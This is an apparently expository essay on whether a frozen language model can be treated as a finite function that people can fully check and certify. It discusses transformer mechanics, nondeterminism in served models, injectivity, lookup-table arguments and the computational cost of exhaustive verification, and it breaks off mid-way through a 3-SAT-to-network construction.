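# Is a Trained Language Model a Bounded Function That Can Be Fully Inspected and Certified?

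## What a trained language model is, and the five steps of the argument

A large language model is a computer system that takes some text and assigns probabilities to the word that might come next. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an introduction for linguists, statisticians and mathematicians, defines it in nearly those terms. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, until its predictions are good. After training, the weights and the procedure for using them are fixed. Some people therefore argue that a trained model is a finite mathematical object, which engineers could in principle enumerate, understand and certify like any other engineered part. This conclusion rests on several separate claims, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

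### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "ing" and "pre" as examples. The model's vocabulary, the complete list of its tokens, also includes single characters so that tokens can spell out any word. In a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models in the older OPT family share a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, although the largest has 1,400 times as many weights as the smallest.

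Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A forward pass is one run of the network, from a string of tokens to probabilities for the next token. In the GPT-style transformer that Phuong and Hutter write out, the forward pass begins with embedding. The network looks up each input token in a table of weights that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The rest of the network works on the resulting sequence of vectors.

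Attention moves information between positions. To update one position, the network multiplies its vector by a learned matrix and gets a "query" $q$. That position and every earlier one supply a "key" $k_t$ and a "value" $v_t$, which come from similar multiplications. Each position then receives a share

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. A position whose key fits the query well therefore contributes a lot. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, a blog post for lay readers, illustrates this with "I saw a black swan and a grey goose. I fed the black". Attention lets the final "black" draw on the earlier text, where "swan" followed the same word.

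Next, a feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The network adds the results of both operations to the running vectors and repeats the pair, layer after layer, with some rescaling in between. At the end, it multiplies the last vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Mathematically, nothing in a forward pass is random.

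Phuong and Hutter fit a complete GPT-style model, including its training and use, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode, so most of a model's size is in its weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a current model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers, with vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input, is one million. Each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. One expert runs for every token, and the layer selects six of the 384 others. As a result, only 49 billion weights are used for any one token, and which ones depends on the input.

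### From probabilities to text

A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token, and generating text requires choosing one. Ordinary software chooses at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always chooses the most likely token.

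The software then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. In this basic loop, a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, each over a slightly longer text. Once the window is full, the software has to drop something, and in the simplest arrangement it drops the oldest token.

Training uses the same forward pass. An algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. DeepSeek did this over 33 trillion tokens for its larger model. Later rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. According to *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, these rounds use example chats, human judgements of which answers are better, and practice in reasoning at length before answering.

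A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change, even during a conversation. A user who pastes worked examples into a prompt may well get better answers, but *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes this "in-context learning" as adaptation without any update to the parameters. The examples change the input to the function but leave the function itself unchanged. If the developer trains the model further, the result is another frozen model with different weights. Developers choose to freeze models, though, and may not always do so. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data as it arrives, among the paradigms that its long context window should help to explore.

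### The five steps

The argument from frozen weights to a certified product goes like this.

1. The frozen model is a finite function. The vocabulary has finitely many tokens and the context window has a maximum length, so only finitely many inputs exist. The network gives each of them one fixed set of probabilities. A table could list the whole mapping in principle.
2. Checking can settle any question about a finite function. Does any input at all make a certain token more likely than one in a thousand? Go down the table and look. Logicians call such a question decidable, which means that some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time, however long it takes.
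3. The weights hold everything that determines the model's behaviour, so an inspector can examine all of it. Every number is in the file, and anyone with the file can record every intermediate result of a forward pass.
4. What people can inspect, they can certify. A certificate is checkable evidence that a stated property holds, over stated inputs, with stated strength. It needs a specification, an exact statement of the property that the system is supposed to have.
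5. A certificate for the model carries over to the product. People use a deployed system, which is the model together with its prompts, its tools, the hardware that serves it, the users' data and a wrapper. The wrapper is the ordinary software that calls the model, supplies its prompts, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls.

The first steps of the argument are easy to see in a very small model. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three. It has fourteen possible inputs: two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. They ran the network on all of them, which gave them its entire behaviour in a 14-by-14 table. Any question about how this network behaves can be answered from that table.

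Steps 2 and 3 are separate routes to a certificate, though people who make the argument tend to conflate them. Enumeration goes through the network's inputs and checks its outputs without examining the weights. Inspection tries to establish something about all inputs at once from the weights. A million-token window may make enumeration hopeless without ruling out a proof from the weights, and testing may still provide some confidence even if the weights are unreadable.

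### Which steps people accept

Zekri and colleagues state step 1 formally. For a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, the model is a function from all token strings of length up to $K$ to probability distributions over the vocabulary. They call the number of such strings prohibitively large and do their theory without listing them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a paper on verifying language models, starts from the same description but stops at step 2, because the number of strings up to length $n$ grows like $T^n$, and in the worst case a checker that can only query the model has to try them all. Its alternative is to verify a property over sets of inputs that have a compact description, such as all strings that fit a simple formal grammar, which keeps some of step 4 but gives up the exhaustive check.

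Step 3 is where people can use the same words and mean different things. *Transformer ≠ Computer*, an essay on a personal blog, puts it about as strongly as anyone: *Transformer ≠ Computer* calls the surrounding code "plumbing" and locates everything that decides what the model says in the frozen weights. A software engineer with experience of reverse engineering, writing on the blog Made of Bugs, grants that one can trace a model step by step and observe the weights and intermediate values at every point. What people want from it, the engineer continues, is a set of algorithms and names that a human can follow and use to predict the model, and the trace does not supply those. (Whether possession of the weights makes a model a "white box" is a dispute in its own right.)

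One reason for the difficulty is superposition. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* explains that a model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers cannot give every token its own number, so different tokens have to share. The post describes this overlap as manageable. It describes overlapping computations as a greater concern, where groups of the network's units do several jobs together and no unit has a job that one could name.

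There is reason to doubt step 5 even before considering the product. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo (2023) separates "Static GPT", the function that a single forward pass computes, from "Dynamic GPT", the process that results when software samples a token, appends it, drops the oldest one and runs the network again. Nardo thinks that even if research into the network's internals made the static function entirely predictable, this would not automatically extend to the dynamic process, because simple rules can produce very complex systems. Nardo compares it to a chess program, whose play depends wholly on the processor, although studying the processor is a poor way to understand the play. If that is right, more work would be needed before a certificate for one forward pass covered a single paragraph of output, let alone a product with tools and memory. However, this is an analogy,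 and some properties might still carry over quite easily.

### Dullien's essay and the replies to it

The security researcher Thomas Dullien, who also writes as Halvar Flake, set out the function view in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, published in July 2025 on his blog, ADD / XOR / ROL. Dullien describes a token as a point in $n$-dimensional space and a text as a path through such points. The model takes the last $c$ points of the path, computes probabilities for the next one and picks at random. Fixing the random seed, the starting number that determines a computer's random draws, makes the model a mapping of the form $(\mathbb{R}^n)^c \to (\mathbb{R}^n)^c$. Dullien finds it baffling that people ascribe ethics, values or consciousness to such a mapping, and compares doing so to fearing that a numerical weather simulation might wake up.

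This is close to step 1, though not the same claim, since a space of real numbers has infinitely many points and the finiteness comes from the tokens. On the later steps Dullien is no optimist. Safety, for Dullien, means being able to put a number on the probability of undesirable sequences and to bound it. For one given sequence $y_1 \dots y_m$ after a prompt $x$ the calculation is trivial, because the probabilities simply multiply:

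$$P(y_1 \dots y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{i-1})$$

The total risk is the sum of this quantity over every undesirable sequence. Of calculating that sum, Dullien writes, "We can't, currently". One reason is computational, which is a practical problem for step 2. The other is that people can describe "undesirable" only by example, so step 4 lacks its specification. Dullien also observes that for any undesirable output shorter than the window, someone can pick the context that maximizes its probability. A bound that holds for ordinary prompts may therefore not hold for a prompt that an attacker has chosen.

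The standard reply is that we can't tell how capable or dangerous something is from the fact that it is a function. A function is any rule that assigns one output to each input. The rule that returns its input unchanged is a function, and so is a rule that takes a description of a computer network and returns the commands for breaking into it. Dullien had encountered a short version of this objection before writing, when someone answered that a brain is "just some proteins and currents". If the laws of physics fix how a brain changes from one moment to the next, then a brain also maps one long list of numbers to another, but it doesn't follow that people are harmless.

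Dullien answers that human thought came from hundreds of millions of years of selection, that it involves hormones and an enormous flow of sensory input, and that nobody can begin to calculate the probability that a given person will utter a given sentence. This is a real difference in what outsiders can compute, but it has no direct bearing on what the system can do. This reply does not refute most of the essay, because Dullien never argues that language models are weak or safe. Dullien expects them to keep solving new problems and says that when a randomized sequence generator feeds into a computer's command line, "literally anything can happen".

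The reply has more force against people who do go from "function" to "too simple". *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co.* (2025), by the economist Brad DeLong, says language models are much too simple for words like "reasoning" and "planning" to be useful. Its subtitle calls them kernel smoothers, which are statistical methods that predict by averaging over nearby examples. DeLong was responding to a description of how the model Claude, writing a rhyming couplet, activates candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. Language models may be that simple, but calling them kernel smoothers doesn't show it. We have to observe what happens inside the network as it gets to the second line. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges the same caution about assuming that something must or cannot happen inside a language model, and *Associative Memories are Turing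 Complete* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) even calls the transformer a programmable computer.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Sean Goedecke accepts the mapping but rejects the ban on human words. He points out that the later rounds of training narrow a model from all the text that humans might write to the sort of text that one personality would produce, so saying that OpenAI's model 4o is more obsequious than its model o3 is a compact way to report a real difference in behaviour. He also rejects the ban on moral grounds, because people have often been wrong to deny feelings to others and he is not entirely certain that these models have no inner life.

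The disagreement over vocabulary matters for certification. Dullien wants statements about sequences and probabilities, which a proof can handle. But the properties people want certified, such as honesty or the absence of manipulation, are described in Goedecke's kind of language, and translating them into statements about sequences and probabilities is an unsolved problem.

### Why the answer matters

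A developer who believes steps 1 to 4 has reason to spend on proofs and on reverse engineering the weights. One who rejects step 2 or 3 will rely on tests, monitoring, and limits in the wrapper. Auditors need to know what they would be vouching for and what access to ask for, since querying the model, inspecting its weights, and examining the whole deployed system would support quite different statements.

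Regulators have to decide what a certificate covers and which changes void it. According to DeepSeek's report, for example, the wrapper adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message, when the model runs in its highest reasoning mode. The instruction changes the output but not the weights, so a rule that certifies the weights file would treat both configurations as one product.

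Some of the conditions already apply to very small networks. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes networks that a language model writes directly from a specification, each with a certificate stating the inputs and computer arithmetic for which the network is exact. The paper warns that a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, passes just as readily as a right one. The network also fails silently on inputs outside the certificate, so it has to ship with its stated limits and a guard that enforces them. Proposals for provably safe AI would likewise need correct specifications and enforced limits, but for systems many orders of magnitude larger and properties much harder to write down than a tax schedule.

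## Whether the model is a finite function

Step 1 of the argument is that a frozen model is a fixed mapping with finitely many possible inputs. This is true when one fixed program runs the network on one type of machine. It is not strictly true of the services people use, where the reply to a prompt can depend on what other customers are sending at the same moment. People also tend to infer more from step 1 than it supports, partly because "bounded" can mean several things.

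### Four meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that the model has finitely many possible inputs. This limit comes from the context window, not from the transformer's formula. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) defines a transformer as a map from token strings of any length.

It can also mean that the numbers inside the model have finite precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so every intermediate result takes one of finitely many values. Theorists often assume unlimited precision instead, which overestimates what transformers can do, according to Li and Cotterell (2025) in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*. They found that, in strings of any length, a transformer with fixed precision can recognize exactly the same patterns as a restricted kind of finite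 automaton. This machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between finitely many states, and can never return to a state it has left. It can check whether some symbol occurred earlier, but not whether brackets match in strings of every length, even if they nest only a few levels deep. When Li and Cotterell trained transformers on a range of patterns, the networks generalized perfectly to longer strings for the patterns such a machine can recognize and made errors on the rest.

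This theorem restricts a single network that must be correct on inputs of every length, so it excludes less for a model with a fixed window, which can read only finitely many strings. An automaton for a finite list of strings can branch like a tree and never return to a state it has left, so for any such list there is a sufficiently large transformer that recognizes it.

Finite precision also limits what a model can write. Meyer and colleagues treat the vectors of an $m$-token prompt as one point in a space of $dm$ dimensions, where $d$ is the length of each vector. If the vectors stay within a radius $r$ and the network cannot distinguish numbers closer than $\varepsilon$, it can tell apart at most

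$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

prompts of that length. At temperature zero each of them leads to one text, so this is also a cap on the number of different texts. But the number of conceivable texts grows exponentially with their length, and past a certain multiple of $m$ it overtakes the cap. Some texts are then out of reach for every prompt of $m$ tokens, which Meyer and colleagues offer as an explanation of why transformers fail to copy long sequences.

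Other people mean that the model does a fixed amount of work per token, which is nearly right. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no open-ended loops. The work grows with the length of the text, because attention compares each position with all earlier ones, but the context window limits it. So a forward pass always finishes, and an engineer can calculate the maximum number of operations in advance. A hard question goes through the same number of layers as an easy one, although the model can do more computation on it by generating more tokens.

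The finiteness of the function doesn't bound the model's effects in the world. A function with only two possible outputs can control whether a valve opens. A command that deletes a company's database is only a few tokens long, so the cap on reachable texts doesn't rule it out. The effects depend on the tools and permissions around the model. A developer can limit the effects, for example by restricting the model to three approved replies, but that bound comes from the developer's restriction, not from the function being finite.

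### The formula, the program and the service

At least three different things go by the name of "the function" that a model computes.

One way to define the model is as a formula over real numbers, with exact sums and exponentials. The formula has finitely many inputs, but its probabilities generally have infinitely many digits, so anyone writing out a table of its inputs and outputs would have to round the probabilities.

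Another is a floating-point program that computes the formula with rounded numbers in a fixed order. Each entry in its table is a finite string of bits. This program fits step 1 best, although many such programs exist for a single set of weights.

The last is the service that answers requests. It switches between ways of doing the arithmetic as traffic changes.

The order of operations can change the result because a computer rounds after every step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230. The same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study published by the AI company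 Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a sum of eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Over 10,000 random orderings, the computed total took 102 different values.

This explains how results can differ but not why the order would change from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab reports that a language model's normal forward pass contains no operation whose order depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time. The lab found that a common explanation, that a GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

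The main cause is batching. Servers process many users' requests together to use the hardware more efficiently, and the fastest way to compute a sum depends on how many requests there are. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250, compute each part on a different core and combine the four results. Batch size therefore affects how the additions for the same request are grouped, which changes the last digits of the result.

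Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the software always took the most likely token, and each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Presumably the two continuations had almost the same probability, so a rounding difference was enough to reverse their order, and from then on the model was continuing a different text. When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

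Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, but such differences can also affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang, a widely used serving program. Changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of them, or 2.5%.

A served model's input can therefore include other users' traffic. No text leaks from one conversation into another, but the other requests influence the rounding. Xin and colleagues write the output of a service as

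$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the random seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment (the hardware and serving software) and $T$ a set of fixed choices about the arithmetic. $B$ is the state of the batch, including the requests that run alongside and how much of the prompt the server already has in its cache. The service is batch-invariant if $F$ has the same value for every $B$.

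A server's memory is finite, so $B$ has finitely many values too, and we can keep step 1 for the service by counting $B$ as part of the input. But someone who checks the model's reply to a prompt on an idle machine has then checked only one value of $B$, and a customer's request may run with another. We can instead treat the batch as noise, in which case a prompt has a set of possible outputs instead of one. A certificate can still hold if it leaves a margin for rounding, which a certificate for an exact text does not. For example, if the program gives a forbidden token a probability of one in a billion and the certificate only requires less than one in a thousand, rounding is unlikely to matter.

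Even without other users, a set of weights doesn't specify a single program. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly use one program to generate text and another to recompute the probabilities of the same tokens under the same weights. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs computed exactly the same probability for between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens, depending on the setup. The mismatch can be bad enough to make training collapse, so developers have a reason to fix it apart from certification.

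### What reproducible serving takes

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define a reproducible service. Their definition holds fixed the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can influence a value. The service is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler get bit-for-bit the same scores and tokens, up to the end of the shorter reply. Such a service is a function of the prompt and the sampler's starting state, but they note that it may not compute what the model's designers intended.

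Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, and proved by machine that it meets the definition. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs to the arithmetic. The other shows that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order for every batch. The proof assumes that some components are correct, including the compiler that turns the routines into GPU instructions. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched exactly. Under those assumptions, step 1 is proved for a service built like this.

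The deterministic modes that people can already switch on are less reliable. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of such modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. The tests varied the batch, how the software split the prompt, whether the model had read or generated the text, and what was already in the cache. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations produced no mismatches. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, so reproducibility on one model is weak evidence that another model will be reproducible.

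Making output reproducible used to slow serving a lot, but the slowdown has shrunk quickly. In the first experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 when made reproducible, and 42 after some improvement. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server lost 56% of its throughput when one request that required reproducible output joined ten ordinary ones, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the size of the batch they receive, which raised throughput by 15 to 324% over batch-invariant serving. Xin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving. Their method, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

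Reproducible serving is still the exception. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described it as largely confined to debugging and verification. According to *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariance feature is in beta and operators have to turn it on. DeepSeek goes further by building batch-invariant routines into the software that trains DeepSeek-V4, according to Qin and colleagues.

Most commercial services promise little about whether a model will repeat its output. Anthropic warns customers that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Some of its newer models don't accept that setting. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, and its *Release notes* for October 2026 list the same possible error for Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, offers only a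 "best effort" to repeat a reply when the customer supplies the same seed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, calls some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and the identifier of the server configuration both match. Cohere's *Predictable outputs* makes a stronger promise that the same seed will produce the same tokens, though an update to the model may end this.

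### Whether different prompts stay different inside the model

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, over real numbers, the map from prompts to a language model's final vector at the last token is injective for almost every setting of the weights. This holds even though several of the model's operations discard information. The model computes its probabilities from that final vector.

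The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. The usual components of a transformer make this function real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. So the weights that give both prompts the same final vector have volume zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that do this for at least one pair also have volume zero, and weights drawn at random at the start of training fall outside that set with probability one. A training step never maps a region with volume to one without, so the trained weights also fall outside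 the set with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found none in more than 343 billion pairs per model. With an algorithm called SipIt, they recovered 20-token prompts from the internal vectors of the small model GPT-2 without error, in 28 seconds on average. Anyone who stores a model's internal vectors should probably assume they are storing the users' text.

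Finite precision weakens the theorem. A computer can represent only finitely many settings of the weights, and any finite set has volume zero, so a result that holds with probability one over the real numbers doesn't guarantee anything about a particular weights file. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer but warns that it may fail when training uses coarse rounding, and calls that case an open problem.

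Collisions must exist among long prompts, because there are more possible prompts than final vectors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168 numbers, so at 32 bits per number, each vector holds about 229,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so a prompt of 14,000 tokens takes about 238,000 bits. The model's window is a million tokens, so it can accept prompts this long. This doesn't contradict the experiments, since a search through billions of pairs covers almost none of the possible ones, and colliding prompts may well look like gibberish.

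How much rounding it takes to produce collisions in practice depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights in 8 bits and in 4 bits and still found no collisions; the smallest distances even grew. Von Strauss instead rounded the intermediate results and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the later layers. The formula is thus injective over the real numbers, but the program that runs it is only approximately injective.

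### Markov chains and lookup tables

Zekri and colleagues describe the whole text generator, including the random choice of tokens, as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the entire text in the context window, and each token in the vocabulary leads to one possible next state. A Markov chain need not have a short memory, like a phone keyboard that guesses from the last word or two, because the definition doesn't limit how much text a state can hold.

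Zekri and colleagues use this description to show that if the process continues forever, the frequencies of different texts settle to fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. In their toy network of 0s and 1s, the one with fourteen possible inputs, the frequencies took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, they had not settled after a million steps.

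I would not conclude much about real products from this theorem, because its guaranteed rate is uninformative until the process has generated about two full windows of text. The theorem also requires every token to have a nonzero probability. In floating-point arithmetic a very small probability can become zero, and at temperature zero all tokens but one have zero probability. A generator could then end up in different endless loops from different prompts.

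The Markov description holds for any model with a finite vocabulary and window, whatever its internal structure, which Zekri and colleagues deliberately leave unspecified. Calling a model a lookup table also leaves that structure unspecified. The table correctly describes the function, but training did not fill it in row by row. GPT-3 was trained on about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, and its table has roughly $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries. The network computes the rows from the same weights, and almost all of them are for texts that nobody has ever written.

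In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block showed why this difference matters. Block imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so suppose programmers have written down every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After each further reply, the machine finds one that starts with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. It would converse as well as a clever person. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

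A spreadsheet that lists the toy network's fourteen inputs and their outputs computes the same function without attention, layers or weights. But editing one output cell in the spreadsheet changes only that answer, whereas editing one weight in the network may change all fourteen. Extending the window to four tokens adds inputs that the spreadsheet has no rows for, though the network might handle them after a small modification.

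Nobody could build Block's full machine, because the table would be far too large. That doesn't affect Block's point about what behaviour can show, but it means a real language model can't work like his machine. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion weights, far too few to store the table, so it has to compute its answers in some way that needs less storage. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on the mechanism, and neither good outputs nor the existence of a table can settle it.

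For some certificates, it doesn't matter whether the model is a network or a table of the same inputs and outputs. A guarantee that the model never gives a certain token more than a one in a thousand chance, for example, holds for both if it holds for either. But a claim about how a model reaches its answers, such as that it doesn't consult a user's nationality when it assesses a loan, may be true of one device and false of another with the same table. According to Step 2, checking can settle any question about a finite function, but even checking every input would leave claims of this kind open.

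## Why a finite function can still be impossible to check in practice

Step 2 is right in principle for questions about inputs and outputs, but nobody could compute the complete table of even a small, old model. A checker can sometimes avoid the table by working from the weights, though there are strong reasons to think that no method does this quickly for every network.

### How long a full check of GPT-2 would take

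GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024. The number of inputs that fill the window is therefore

$$50{,}257^{1024} \approx 10^{4814}.$$

Suppose a large computer cluster runs a billion forward passes per second. It would get through all the prompts of a given length in these times:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
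| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | a day and a half |
| 4 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 200 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10²³ | about ten million years |
| 6 tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | about 500 billion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps, because each additional token multiplies the work by 50,257. A cluster fifty thousand times as fast could check prompts only about one token longer in the same time. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about $10^{122}$ bits. A table of all 26-token prompts would have more than $10^{122}$ rows.

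A certificate need not cover every input. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, built prompts from four parts with eight options each and ran their models on all 4,096 combinations. This approach would work for a product in which users choose from menus, but not for one that accepts free text.

Feng and Stiller also proved that an auditor who learns only whether each prompt produces a violation must try every prompt before declaring a model safe. An auditor who declared a model safe after trying all but one prompt would give the same verdict to a model that matched it on those prompts but produced a violation on the last one. A faster check that is always right has to use other information, such as the weights.

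### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

Some people object to step 2 by arguing that no procedure could answer such questions, even with unlimited time. They cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.

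The proof relies on programs that may never finish. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "yes". For any program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$, discards its output and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when $P$ finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker exists.

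A forward pass always finishes, so there is no way to put an arbitrary program $P$ inside it. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, a checker can run them all. The same goes for whole replies if the software stops after a fixed number of tokens, since there are then finitely many ways for the random choices to turn out. (Undecidability can return when a model works with unlimited external memory.)

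Decidability is a weak guarantee, though. Any single yes-or-no question about a single model is decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer. Knowing this doesn't help anyone find out which program is correct.

Kurt Gödel considered a similar gap in mathematics in a 1956 letter that Aaronson discusses. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but a computer can in principle tell whether it has a proof of at most $n$ symbols by searching all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. For $n = 1000$, though, Aaronson writes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. Gödel asked whether there is a much better method than trying every string.

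### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the question, $n$. In this section, $n$ includes the size of the network's description and usually the length of the prompts. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially, like $2^n$. The class P contains the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

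The class NP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes a network print a certain word. The evidence is the prompt, which can be checked by running the network, but finding it may be much harder. For problems in the class co-NP, "no" answers have such evidence. Whether a network is safe on every prompt is a co-NP problem, because one unsafe prompt is enough to show that the answer is "no".

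A problem is hard for a class if an efficient way to solve it would give an efficient way to solve every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, and nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no.

NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are much larger classes. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the evidence can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. EXPSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a problem that is hard for either class has no polynomial-time algorithm.

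### A logic formula as a network

It is easiest to see why networks are hard to check by building one from a problem that is already known to be hard. The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes all the clauses true. Here is a formula with three clauses:

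$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any such formula into a neural network. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that $\lnot x$ becomes $1 - x$. The network uses the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each clause becomes one neuron, which computes ReLU(1 minus the sum of its literals), where the literals are the variables and negated variables in the clause:

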